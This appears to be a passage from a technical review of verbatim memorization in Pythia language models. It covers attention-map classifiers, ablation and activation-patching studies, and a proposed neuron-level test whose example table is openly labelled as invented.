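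Textual matches also did not make recollection candidates more likely to be memorized. This result does not necessarily rule out a role for near-copies or contradict mosaic memory, because textual matches are based only on the prompts, while the fuzzy duplicates in Shilov and colleagues' experiments resemble the whole sequence. Prashanth and colleagues' regressions also include the perplexity of the continuation. If near-copies help by making the continuation more predictable, their effect may appear in a regression mostly as an effect of low perplexity rather than of textual matches.

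Pythia's public checkpoints and training order would allow a more direct test. Researchers could choose many passages that have only one exact copy in the training data. For each passage, they could resume training from the checkpoint before it appears, once with the passage and once without it, as Huang and colleagues did with new text. If only the model trained on the passage can complete it, the model memorized it after one exposure. The test would need thousands of passages, because any such cases are probably rare.

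## Testing the three kinds against attention patterns

Inserting or removing text can show where a model learned a passage, but not whether the model produces recited and recollected passages differently. To look for such differences, Dentan and colleagues had small classifiers identify each kind from the model's attention patterns. If the classifiers often confuse two kinds, the model's attention may work the same way for both, and the distinction may exist only in the sorting rules.

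### Attention weights as images

For a passage of 64 tokens, each attention head computes a 64 by 64 matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of token j in the information that the head adds to the vector for token i. Each row adds up to 1, and the entries above the main diagonal are zero because a head cannot use later tokens. If the third row starts with 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, most of what the head adds at the third token comes from the second. Pythia 12B has 1,440 heads, so one passage produces about three million weights on and below the diagonals.

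Some patterns in these matrices are easy to interpret. A line break often has a high weight for many of the tokens after it, which makes a vertical bar. Repetition makes a line parallel to the main diagonal. For example, in a text that repeats every 12 tokens, a head may connect token 40 with token 28, token 41 with token 29, and so on. A few extra words at the start of the passage move the line but don't change its shape.

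A convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network common in image recognition, suits this kind of data because it slides small filters across an image and calculates how well each part matches them. A filter for diagonal lines can therefore detect them anywhere in the image. A color photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. Dentan and colleagues gave their CNNs one channel for each layer of the language model, or 36 for Pythia 12B. They combined all the heads of a layer into one image by taking either the highest or the average weight at each position.

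### The experiment

Dentan and colleagues studied Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. For each model and each taxonomy, they drew 4,000 training passages and 2,000 test passages per class, with an additional class for passages the model had not memorized. They trained eight CNNs on each set, varying the size and number of filters and the way the CNNs combined the heads, and tested each CNN after one, two and three passes through the training passages. They limited the data and training time so that only obvious differences would produce a high score.

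This gave 2,000 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144,000 predictions per class. These predictions are not independent, because each class had only 2,000 test passages per model and each passage received 24 predictions.

The researchers compared 54 taxonomies of memorized passages. A taxonomy could divide the passages by their number of copies, with a threshold of 5, 50 or 1,000, and by whether they were easy to complete from the prompt. The rule for identifying easy passages was the template test, a broader test that the researchers call "guess", or whether the passage is source code.

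The score for each class is its F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In terms of counts, the F1 score for a class is twice the number of passages the CNNs correctly assign to it, divided by the sum of the number that belong to it and the number assigned to it. A class scores 100% only if the CNNs find all its passages and assign no others to it. Dentan and colleagues ranked the taxonomies by the lowest F1 of any class, because an average could hide one class that the CNNs recognize poorly.

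### Which kinds the classifiers confuse

The table below shows, as percentages, the confusion counts that Dentan and colleagues published for the original taxonomy. Each row shows how the CNNs labeled the passages of one class.

| True class | Not memorized | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not memorized | 84.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 87.5% |
| Recitation | 1.9% | 76.9% | 4.3% | 16.9% | 81.6% |
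| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.2% | 90.0% | 9.7% | 84.6% |
| Recollection | 6.2% | 9.5% | 17.6% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Recollection has by far the lowest F1 score. The CNNs chose it 153,012 times and were right 96,014 times, so its F1 is 2 × 96,014 / (144,000 + 153,012), or 64.7%.

The CNNs confused recollection with both other kinds of memorization, but almost never classified a reconstructed passage as recited. When they mislabeled a recollected passage, they most often labeled it as reconstruction. The narrow template test probably explains many of these cases. One published example is a list of libraries from a build file for the software Kubernetes. Its lines repeat the same long path and differ in one word, such as `coordination` or `core`. The passage fails the template test because of the changing word and has only 5 copies, so it counts as recollection. Its attention weights in layer 7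 have diagonal lines like those of a reconstructed passage of code that draws arrows from `R23` to `Y3`, `R24` to `Y4` and `R25` to `Y5`.

Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a distinct form of memorization, and that recollected passages belong with recitation or reconstruction, whichever their attention weights resemble. They also see this as support for the view that one-shot memory is an illusion. However, the CNNs labeled two thirds of the recollected passages correctly, whereas random guessing would have labeled only a quarter correctly. Recollected passages must therefore differ on average from the others in some way that affects the attention weights, even if the difference is only in the type of text.

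### Which boundary to give up

Taxonomies with fewer classes are easier to learn. With four classes of equal size, random guessing gives an F1 of 25%, and with three it gives 33.3%. Dentan and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect classifier is 100%:

corrected F1 = (F1 − chance) / (100% − chance)

For the original taxonomy, this gives (64.7 − 25) / 75, or about 53%. The table shows the same correction for five other taxonomies. All the taxonomies also have a class for unmemorized text.

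| How the taxonomy divides memorized text | Classes | Lowest F1 | Corrected | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation / reconstruction / recollection | 4 | 64.7% | 53% | 79.6% |
| Up to 50 copies / code with more copies / the rest | 4 | 72.8% | 64% | 77.9% |
| Guess / recall | 3 | 89.0% | 84% | 89.9% |
| Templates / the rest | 3 | 87.7% | 82% | 90.7% |
| More than five copies / the rest | 3 | 80.8% | 71% | 85.1% |
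| Recitation or reconstruction / recollection | 3 | 77.7% | 67% | 82.8% |

The rank of the best four-class taxonomy depends on the choice of score. Its weakest class scores higher than recollection, but its mean F1 is lower than the original taxonomy's. It also keeps a boundary based on the number of copies, so it gives little reason to ignore duplication.

The guess and recall taxonomy has the highest score of all 54, but most of its advantage comes from merging recitation with recollection. A taxonomy that keeps the template test and puts all other memorized text into one class already scores 87.7%. Templated text with many copies counts as a template because the template test comes first. The last two taxonomies in the table also have three classes, so the number of classes can't explain their lower scores. Unlike the two higher-scoring taxonomies, they require the CNNs to separate recited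 from recollected text.

These results count against the boundary between recitation and recollection far more than against reconstruction. The 87.7% is less direct evidence of this than it looks because the merged class is mostly recited text. In the counts by Prashanth and colleagues, these three models recited six to seven times as many passages as they recollected. If the random samples had the same proportions, only about 13% of the merged class was recollected text, and the CNNs could have mislabeled much of it without lowering the score much. So the 87.7% mainly shows that templated and recited text have different attention patterns. The lower scores of the taxonomies that separate recitation from recollection are better evidence that those two have similar patterns.

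Even the lower scores are well above chance. The CNNs could separate passages with more than five copies from the rest with a corrected score of 71%, so the attention weights differ between them. Dentan and colleagues write that there is no meaningful difference between the attention weights of a random string and those of a software license with 50 or 1,000 copies, but they did not test this, because their taxonomies had no class of random strings. They also say their experiments show that duplication is necessary for verbatim memorization, but a comparison of attention weights cannot establish that. A more cautious conclusion is that attention varies less visibly with the number of copies than with repetition within the passage. Some of the variation with the number of copies may come from the text itself, since highly duplicated passages could contain a different mixture of code, boilerplate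 and prose.

### What counts as a guess

Guess, the broader class for predictable text, includes every memorized passage that meets at least one of three conditions:

- it passes the template test;
- the ROUGE-L score between prompt and continuation is at least 0.5;
- the ROUGE-3 score between prompt and continuation is at least 0.5.

All other memorized passages count as recall, which here is unrelated to the recall in the F1 formula. Neither definition depends on the number of copies.

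ROUGE scores measure the overlap between two texts. ROUGE-L is based on the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-3 counts the runs of three consecutive words that both texts contain. Dentan and colleagues use the F1 version of each, which is twice the overlap divided by the total number of words (for ROUGE-L) or three-word runs (for ROUGE-3) in the two texts.

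Suppose the prompt is "the red door is open" and the continuation is "the blue door is open". The longest series of words they share in the same order is "the door is open", which has four words, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. Each text has three runs of three words, and only "door is open" appears in both, so ROUGE-3 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or about 0.33. The passage counts as a guess because its ROUGE-L score is above 0.5.

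The example also shows why "guess" is a misleading name. The model can't tell from the prompt that the next door is blue. The list of tribes from the Book of Revelation would probably count as a guess too, since most of its wording repeats, but the model must still know the names and their order. The rule measures repetition, which is only one source of predictability, so a passage counts as recall when its continuation is easy to predict from general knowledge but shares few words with the prompt.

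Still, the ROUGE conditions correct some obvious errors in the original sorting. Dentan and colleagues label the Kubernetes list a guess, and the `PROBE_CPU` code discussed earlier would very likely count as one too.

It is less clear that the ROUGE conditions improve the match with attention. They raise the lowest F1 from 87.7% to 89.0% but lower the mean from 90.7% to 89.9%. The benchmark happens to show how much such scores vary, because the researchers ran identical divisions under two names. Dividing memorized text at five copies gives the same two classes whether the division is named after recitation or recollection, but the two runs scored 80.8% and 80.4%. The same division at 50 copies scored 76.5% and 77.4%. The 1.3-point gain in the lowest F1 is therefore only slightly larger than the 0.9-point difference between two runs of the same test, although guess scored higher than the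 template test for each of the three models.

Changing the ROUGE thresholds gives similar results. In a separate set of runs, the lowest F1 was 88.8% with both thresholds at 0.5 and 88.4% with both at 0.9, where a passage needs almost complete overlap to qualify by ROUGE. With both at 0.2, it fell to 77.3%, presumably because the guess class then included much ordinary prose. The CNNs evidently recognize strongly repetitive text very well, and the exact thresholds matter little between 0.5 and 0.9.

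### Similar patterns and shared mechanisms

A high score does not prove that two classes depend on different mechanisms. Repetitive text can produce diagonal lines in the attention weights whether or not the model has memorized it. The guess rule selects passages by the overlap between prompt and continuation, so the CNNs may only have recognized that overlap in the attention weights. A good control would be unmemorized text as repetitive as the guess class, but such text is probably rare in the unmemorized class, which was a general sample.

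The same kind of control is missing from a more recent paper, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) found that attention heads in Pythia 2.8B put more than 95% of their weight on a single token 1.4 times as often for memorized text as for unmemorized text. They left a comparison with equally predictable unmemorized text to future work, so the sharp attention could be a sign of memorization or only of predictable text.

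A low score is also weak evidence that two classes share a mechanism. Combining a layer's heads into one image hides which head produced a pattern. If recitation used one head and recollection another, and both heads connected the same tokens, their images would look the same. Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what the information is. They also leave out the MLP blocks, which may store much of the memorized content. Two passages could have identical attention patterns while the model retrieves their words from MLP blocks in different ways. Finally, small CNNs trained on 4,000 passages per class could miss a subtle difference that a larger classifier would find.

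There is some evidence outside the attention weights that recitation and recollection differ. Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive text, then simulated how further training would affect passages that Pythia 1B had memorized. Updates from other training text tended to weaken the model's memory of the recited passages, but on average had little effect on the recollected ones. The model might still use the same components to produce both, but this difference in how well the memories survive training is a reason not to treat the two as identical just because a classifier often confuses them.

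Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only attention and only the Pythia family. The guess taxonomy ranked first for all three sizes, but the study doesn't show whether a model with a different design or different data would produce the same ranking.

### Layers that distinguish guess from recall

Dentan and colleagues also wanted to know which attention weights the CNNs relied on. Standard methods for explaining image classifiers did not work well with up to 36 very different channels, so the researchers developed their own four-step method.

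1. For each passage, they calculate how a small increase in each attention weight would change the CNN's score for each class. They use guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works backward through the CNN, so that only possible evidence in favor of a class remains.
2. From the value for the correct class, they subtract the average value for the other classes. This removes features that all the classes have in common, such as the high weights on the main diagonal.
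3. They set negative results to zero and divide the rest by the largest result for that passage.
4. They multiply each result by the actual attention weight at that position, take the highest product among the heads of each layer, and average over all passages in the class and all the CNNs.

Suppose that a passage belongs to recall, and that at one position step 1 gives 0.6 for recall, 0.2 for guess and 0.1 for unmemorized text. Step 2 gives 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. If the largest result for the passage is 0.9, step 3 gives 0.5. Multiplying this by an attention weight of 0.4 gives 0.2. If the weight were zero, the product would be zero, however sensitive the CNN is to that position.

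For Pythia 12B, the evidence for guess is mainly in the lower layers and peaks at layer 6. The map for that layer has diagonal lines in the prompt columns, which connect the continuation with the parts of the prompt that it repeats. Layers 7 to 9 look similar. The evidence for recall is strongest in the last layer, just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it. Layers 31 to 35 show the same pattern. The evidence for unmemorized text is concentrated in the middle layers.

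Dentan and colleagues interpret the result for guess as copying of form, which needs no complex processing and so can happen early. For recall, they build on the proposal by Huang and colleagues that the prompt encodes only some tokens of the continuation and the model fills in the others with its general language ability. They suggest that the model fills these gaps through the short-range attention in the last layers. They also suggest why Stoehr and colleagues found an important head in a low layer of GPT-Neo. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in that study were code, which often has the regular form typical of guess.

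The lower-layer result for guess is plausible, since the diagonal lines correspond to visible repetition in the text. The interpretation of recall is more speculative. Attention to the preceding few tokens is useful for almost any text. It helps the CNNs identify recall, but this does not show that the model needs it to reproduce a memorized passage. The method also cannot display evidence from missing attention, because step 4 removes every position where the weight is zero. For example, the CNNs may identify recall partly by the absence of the diagonal lines typical of guess.

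These maps show what the CNNs used to classify passages, and the language model may depend on other components to produce those passages. Dentan and colleagues call their localization indirect and suggest checking it by disabling attention blocks separately for guess and recall. The results for the last layers call for particular caution because Eichin and colleagues, using gradients instead of attention weights, found that Pythia 1B learned both recited and recollected passages largely in its lower layers, and more in the MLP blocks than in attention. Both results could be right if a model stores a passage in one place and completes the wording in another, but an attention map alone cannot show where the passage is stored.

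## Finding the parts of the model each kind depends on

Attention maps don't show which components the model needs to produce a passage. Researchers can test this by disabling part of the model (ablation) and checking which memorized passages it can still complete. If recitation, reconstruction and recollection used different neurons, disabling the neurons for one kind should have little effect on the other two. No published experiment seems to have tried this for all three kinds. Most relevant studies treat memorized text as a single group, and in 2024 they disagreed about whether even this group depends on particular parts of the model.

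### The 2024 dispute

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They compared 442 paragraphs whose last 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly with 12,422 paragraphs for which it produced at most ten correct tokens before its first mistake. They calculated gradients for both groups, which measure how much the loss on a text (the logarithm of its perplexity) would change if each parameter changed slightly. The gradients for memorized paragraphs were relatively larger in the lower layers, and one attention head in layer 1 stood out.

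This head attends mainly to rare tokens. When the researchers ranked the tokens of each paragraph by frequency, the head's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with the rank. They suggest that the model may look up a paragraph by its rare words. Some of their other results fit this idea. For example, replacing the single word "email" in a newsletter sign-up notice, about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens.

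They then tried to make the model forget the memorized paragraphs by training only the 0.1% of its weights with the largest gradients. This worked better than training all the weights, while training a random 0.1% failed. However, small changes to the weights with the largest gradients by definition affect the loss most, so this result is to be expected wherever the model stores the text. Hase and Bansal (2023) had already shown in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that editing weights far from where localization methods place a fact can still change it. Stoehr and colleagues' experiments with activation patching, a method explained below, also pointed to components other than the head.

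Their sample probably contains little reconstruction, because they removed paragraphs where fewer than half of the tokens were distinct. The memorized examples they published, such as a trademark notice from Major League Baseball, look like recitation.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, searched for neurons instead of heads. They first checked whether search methods could find a memory whose location they knew. To create one, they trained only the output weights of a random 0.1% of a model's neurons on a new sentence until the model had memorized it. The most successful method overall, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons can be switched off while the model still predicts the sentence well. When it selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer of Pythia 6.9B, it found 82.3% of the trained neurons, compared with the 0.5% expected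 from random selection.

They then applied the same methods to 505 passages that Pythia 6.9B had memorized in its ordinary training. For each passage, they disabled the selected neurons in every layer except the lowest and measured the share of continuation tokens that the model predicted correctly, given the correct tokens before them. The table shows how much this share fell, in percentage points.

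| Neurons disabled in each layer | Target passage | Other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, selected by Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.5%, selected by Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| 0.5%, selected by integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.5%, selected at random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In this model, 0.5% is about 2,500 neurons. They clearly matter more for the target passage than for other memorized text, but they are not specific to it. In GPT2-XL, disabling the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Whether memorized passages share neurons may therefore depend more on their subject than on their number of copies. Chang and colleagues found that disabling neurons across many layers erased a passage more effectively than disabling the same number in one layer, except in layer 1, where disabling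 them damaged all the memorized passages.

### Activation patching

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization*, Huang and colleagues rejected the idea that memorized text depends on dedicated weights or mechanisms. Much of their evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the same part from another run.

1. Run the model on a memorized prompt and the continuation so far, and note the next token.
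2. Run it on a random text from the Pile, and save the vector at one layer and one token position.
3. Repeat the first run, but insert the saved vector at the same layer and position.
4. Check whether the next token changes.

If the token changes, the model was using information at that location. Huang and colleagues repeated the test at every layer and every position in the prompt. If p is the share of replacements at a location after which the model still produces the memorized token, then

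dependence on the prompt = 1 − the lowest p at any location

If replacing one vector changes the token in 90 of 100 trials, and no other vector has a larger effect, the dependence is 0.9. (The paper prints "max" where this formula has the lowest value. That must be a mistake, because the first token of a continuation would then usually score near 0, and the paper gives it a score of 1.)

Huang and colleagues tested 50 inserted sequences in Pythia 160M and found similar patterns for 50 memorized sequences in Pythia 6.9B. Later tokens in the continuation depended less on the prompt, and some tokens did not depend on it at all, such as a closing parenthesis that depended on the opening one. From these results, they conclude that no single vector in the prompt encodes the whole continuation, and they propose that the model memorizes only some of the tokens and fills in the rest.

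The first conclusion is well supported, but a token that does not depend on the prompt may still be memorized. When the model predicts the twentieth token of a continuation, its input includes the previous 19, and it could use those to retrieve the twentieth. Replacing one vector at a time also misses any information that several vectors each carry, because the model can still get it from the others.

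Huang and colleagues also patched between the paired models from their insertion experiments. They copied internal states from the treatment model, which had memorized a sequence, into the control model, which had not trained on it. Copying the last layer's vectors made the control model produce the next memorized token in 85% of cases, but copying from any single layer did not regularly make it produce four memorized tokens in a row.

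They used the same method to estimate how much of the work the control model's own components could do. For an MLP block, they compared three success rates: without copying anything into the block (p_none), after copying the block's input from the treatment model (p_in), and after copying its output (p_out). The control model's share is

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If the three rates were 10%, 40% and 60%, R would be 30/50, or 0.6. The control model's block would provide 60% of the benefit of the treatment model's block. R was above 0.5 for most MLP and attention blocks. It was about 0.3 for the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4, so these blocks probably store much of what the treatment model learned about the sequences.

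The findings from 2024 conflict less than they seem to. Disabling a component tests whether it is necessary for producing the text, while copying its state into another model tests whether that state is sufficient. An attention head that picks out rare words could be necessary for reciting a paragraph without containing any of its text. The studies also examined different parts of the model. Chang and colleagues searched only the MLP blocks, so they could not have found an important attention head. Stoehr and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found signs of memorization in the lower layers.

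### Disabling attention in the late layers

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached a different conclusion about the layers. They disabled attention in one whole layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself, which stopped the layer from moving information between positions but left its MLP block working as before. They tested four Pythia models from 1.4B to 12B and two GPT-Neo models, using 15,000 heavily memorized passages for each family.

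In GPT-Neo 1.3B, disabling attention in many layers, particularly in the last quarter, greatly reduced memorization but hardly affected the model's scores on standard tests. Disabling it in an early layer made the output incoherent. The Pythia models showed the same pattern, but memorization fell less in the larger models. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization.

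Late attention seems to contribute to memorization, which agrees with the attention maps of Dentan and colleagues, where the evidence for recall was strongest in the last layers. It is harder to justify the claim that memorization depends primarily on late attention, because the experiment cannot show whether the early layers also held memories. Disabling early attention stopped almost all memorization, but it also broke the whole model.

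Menta and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem about how the disturbance from a disabled layer spreads. Roughly, if α is the weight that the last token gives to itself, M is the largest distance between its vector and that of any other token, and ‖W‖ measures how much the MLP block can stretch a vector, the change in the layer's output is at most

(1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α)

plus an error term, because the formula treats the MLP block as linear. A similar limit for the next layer shows that the disturbance can grow as it passes upward. But these are only upper limits. They allow early changes to have larger effects without proving that they do.

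Memorization scores are easier to disrupt than most test scores, because a single wrong token makes a passage fail the extraction test. Menta and colleagues partly address this by also measuring the share of correct tokens, which fell as well. A stronger control would be equally predictable text that the model had not trained on. They did not test the MLP blocks or separate the kinds of memorization.

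### Splitting each training update into its effects

In a September 2026 study, Eichin and colleagues came closest to comparing the kinds directly, though they left out reconstruction. They compared each model's 32 recited and 32 recollected passages with two unmemorized control groups of the same size, one with more than five copies and one with at most five.

Whenever training updates the parameters, the loss on any given passage changes slightly. Eichin and colleagues split this change into contributions from each sequence in the training batch, from momentum (the part of an update carried over from earlier steps) and from weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters a little at every step. The contribution of one source to the change in loss on passage x is

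contribution = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. The vector u is the source's part of the update, which training subtracts from the parameters. The formula has three factors:

- **Sensitivity**, ‖Φ‖, is the length of the gradient. It measures how strongly the loss on x reacts to changes in the parameters.
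- **Update size**, ‖u‖, is how far the source moves the parameters.
- **Alignment**, cos(Φ, u), runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the source moves them in a direction that helps with x.

With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.05 and an alignment of 0.3, the contribution is −0.03, so the loss falls and the model predicts the passage better. An alignment of −0.3 would raise the loss by the same amount. If the alignment is zero, the update changes the model without changing its loss on the passage.

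A passage's alignment with its own update would be close to 1 if training simply followed the gradient. But Pythia's training algorithm, AdamW, divides each parameter's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, which turns the update in a different direction. In Pythia 1B, the groups differed clearly for most of training:

| Passages | Alignment with their own update | Alignment with updates from other training text |
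|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorized | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on a recited passage is therefore especially effective at improving the model's prediction of it, but training on other text undoes some of the improvement. This would explain why the model needs many copies to memorize these passages. Eichin and colleagues think the model can retain recollected passages from few copies because it stores them in directions that other updates seldom change.

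The difference could arise even if the model stores both kinds in the same way. Other training text might erode some passages faster than others. A passage with two copies would then usually have to erode slowly to remain extractable at the end of training, while a passage with a thousand copies could remain extractable even if it eroded quickly. Recollected passages would therefore erode more slowly on average, because most of the rarely copied passages that erode quickly would no longer be extractable.

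The measurements also come from simulated updates. Eichin and colleagues inserted the chosen passages into a batch of 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data and calculated what one update would do at each saved checkpoint. They had to leave out momentum and estimate the typical gradient sizes from another 256 sequences, because the public checkpoints don't include either. The results describe how training would have affected each passage at a given checkpoint, which may differ from what happened when the model trained on it.

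### Where the learning and the erosion occur

The formula also works for parts of the model, because the layers' contributions add up to the total. In Pythia 1B, memorized passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers and had the highest alignment with their own updates there. The MLP blocks contributed more to this alignment than any other type of component, and about twice as much as they did for unmemorized passages. For recollected passages, the input embeddings, which turn each token into its first vector, contributed about as much as the MLP blocks.

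The erosion of recited passages happened mostly in layers 0 to 3. Both weight decay and training on other text contributed to it. These effects were weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly helped memorization. This may be one reason larger models forget less.

### Predicting memorization early in training

If these measurements reflect something important about memorization, they should help identify the memorized passages before training ends. Eichin and colleagues therefore added five of them to the loss-based classifier described earlier: the sensitivity, the size of the passage's update, and the passage's alignment with that update, with other training text and with weight decay. They tested the classifier only on passages left out of its training.

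| Information from step 10,000 | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Loss and the five measurements | 90.6% | 88.3% |

For Pythia 1B, the five measurements without the loss gave an accuracy of only 75.0%. With the loss included, accuracy peaked at 96.1% by step 40,000. The improvement at step 10,000 amounts to only eight more correct answers on the 128 passages for Pythia 1B and 14 more for Pythia 6.9B.

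A passage's alignment with its own update gave the classifier little information beyond the loss. Sensitivity and alignment with other training text were more informative, presumably because the loss measures how well the model has learned a passage so far but not how easily the model will forget it. The classifier only separated memorized from unmemorized passages, so its accuracy doesn't show that recitation and recollection differ.

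### Ablating parameters and heads

Eichin and colleagues then tested whether the finished models depended on the parameters that had contributed most. They added up each parameter's contributions to the 64 memorized passages over the checkpoints so far, set the most influential parameters to zero and repeated the extraction test.

When parameters were selected by their contributions up to training step 2,000, setting 0.02% of Pythia 1B's eligible parameters to zero stopped the finished model from completing nearly all of the memorized passages. When contributions from later in training were included, 0.002% was enough, which is at most about 20,000 of the model's billion parameters. The smaller ablations raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1, which raises perplexity by up to about 10%, but the largest ones damaged the model in general. Similar ablations worked in the other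 models tested, which had up to 2.8B parameters.

Eichin and colleagues excluded the input embeddings from the ranking. When they included them, the embeddings dominated it, and removing them harmed the model's general predictions as fast as it reduced memorization. A component can evidently carry a large share of the learning signal without being specific to memorized text. The reverse also seems possible, since most of the parameters in the successful ablations belonged to attention, although the MLP blocks had shown the strongest alignment. Perhaps the MLP blocks spread their contribution over many parameters, so that few of them ranked near the top.

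Because of this result, the researchers also disabled individual heads in the three attention layers with the most relevant alignment. Most heads made little difference when disabled. But without head 0 in layer 0, Pythia 1B completed only 5 of the 32 sampled recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected ones, whereas it had completed nearly all of them with the head intact. The loss on the control passages also rose by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity, which suggests that the head does more than retrieve memorized text.

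Disabling a single head had this effect in models with up to 1B parameters but not in those with 1.4B or more. Larger models may have several heads that can perform the same function.

The remaining passages, five of one kind and one of the other, are only weak evidence that recollection depends more on this head, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time if ablation affected both kinds equally. The extraction test also exaggerates the damage, since a model can fail to complete almost every passage while still getting most of the tokens right. If its chance of getting each token right were 94.5%, it would complete about 5 of 32 passages, and at 90% about 1 of 32.

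The parameter ablation also cannot show whether recitation and recollection use different parts of the model. Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters on both kinds together, so the selected set could consist of parameters that both kinds need or of separate parameters for each. Zeroing the whole set would stop both kinds in either case. They also ablated individual weights and whole heads, not neurons.

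### Narrow and general neurons

Each kind of memorization could plausibly depend on separate neurons, because some neurons have very specific roles. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to particular entities, using 200 entities from a set of factual questions. They found such neurons mostly in early layers, and disabling them impaired the model's knowledge of the corresponding entities. Memorization of a rare passage about one person might depend on such neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also describes neurons with narrow triggers, such as month names or a pair of opening braces.

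*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) identified "context neurons" in the Pythia models. These neurons respond only in a certain language or type of text. One neuron in Pythia 1B, for example, responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Disabling such neurons mainly affects the model's performance on the type of text they respond to, and the effect depends strongly on model size. Disabling one neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model, which has about 524,000. In a large model, researchers would have to disable many neurons together to see much effect.

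Neurons at the other extreme are active in many contexts. Reconstruction might depend more on these, since the model can use the same ability to continue any numbered list. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) offer some indirect support in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*. They found different sets of neurons for memorizing and generalizing in a GPT-2 model trained from scratch and a further-trained Llama 3.2 model. If Pythia has a similar division, reconstruction should be easier to separate from the other two kinds than those two are from each other. But they used tasks designed for the purpose and did not sort memorized text into the three kinds. No study seems to compare how specialized the neurons for recited, reconstructed and recollected text are.

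Research on image models has come closer to comparing the effects of ablation on different kinds of memorization. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that image classifiers often needed only about five neurons or channels to memorize an unusual training example. *Finding NeMo* (2024) studied diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts. Disabling only a few neurons was often enough to stop a model from reproducing a training image exactly. Stopping template memorization, where the model reproduces only part of an image or its general composition, often required disabling more. This shows that ablation can give different results for different kinds of memorization, but template memorization in images has little in common with completing a numbered list.

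### A test for separate neurons

Researchers could settle much of this with Pythia by ranking its neurons separately for each kind, disabling each set and measuring the effect on every kind and on ordinary text. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on several cultures in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling the neurons associated with one culture raised perplexity most on text about that culture and had minimal effect on text about the others. The paper also distinguishes "pure" culture neurons from those shared with a language, and the pure ones accounted for about 76.3% of the total effect. Researchers would likewise need to separate memorization neurons specific to one kind from those shared between kinds.

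The published lists contain enough passages for researchers to use a thousand or more of each kind instead of 32. Even reconstruction, the rarest kind, has 55,114 passages for Pythia 12B. Researchers would rank the neurons on half of the passages and measure the effects on the other half, because otherwise they might find only neurons that matter for the passages used in the ranking. They would also need unmemorized passages of each type, including repetitive text and text with many copies, to exclude neurons that help with any predictable text or boilerplate.

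The overlap between the rankings would provide a first indication. If researchers picked two sets of 1,000 neurons at random from 100,000, each neuron in the first set would have a 1% chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 10 neurons

An overlap of 100 would be far above chance, since the standard deviation is about 3, but it would not necessarily show a shared mechanism. If both rankings favored the lower layers, and those layers contained 10,000 neurons, choosing at random within them would give an overlap of about 100. The comparison should therefore use random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer.

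A small overlap could also result from unreliable rankings. To check this, the researchers could rank the neurons separately on two halves of the recited passages. If the two recitation sets shared 400 neurons, while a recitation set and a recollection set shared only 50, recitation and recollection would probably depend on different neurons. If the two recitation sets also shared only 50, the researchers couldn't tell whether the two kinds depend on different neurons.

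Ablating the neurons would then show whether they matter for the output. The table gives invented results, showing by how many percentage points the share of correctly predicted tokens falls.

| Neurons disabled | Recited text | Reconstructed text | Recollected text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top set for recitation | 55 | 7 | 50 | 2 |
| Top set for reconstruction | 6 | 52 | 8 | 2 |
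| Top set for recollection | 48 | 9 | 58 | 2 |
| Random set from the same layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These results would mean that recitation and recollection depend largely on the same neurons and reconstruction on others. The 50 and the 48 would be close to the other small numbers if each kind depended on separate neurons, and the first three rows would look alike if all three kinds depended on the same ones.

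Evidence that recitation and recollection depend on separate neurons would need to show that one set matters more for recitation and another matters more for recollection. Showing only that disabling one set harms recollection more than recitation would not be enough. The model may have learned recollected passages less securely, in which case almost any damage would affect them more.

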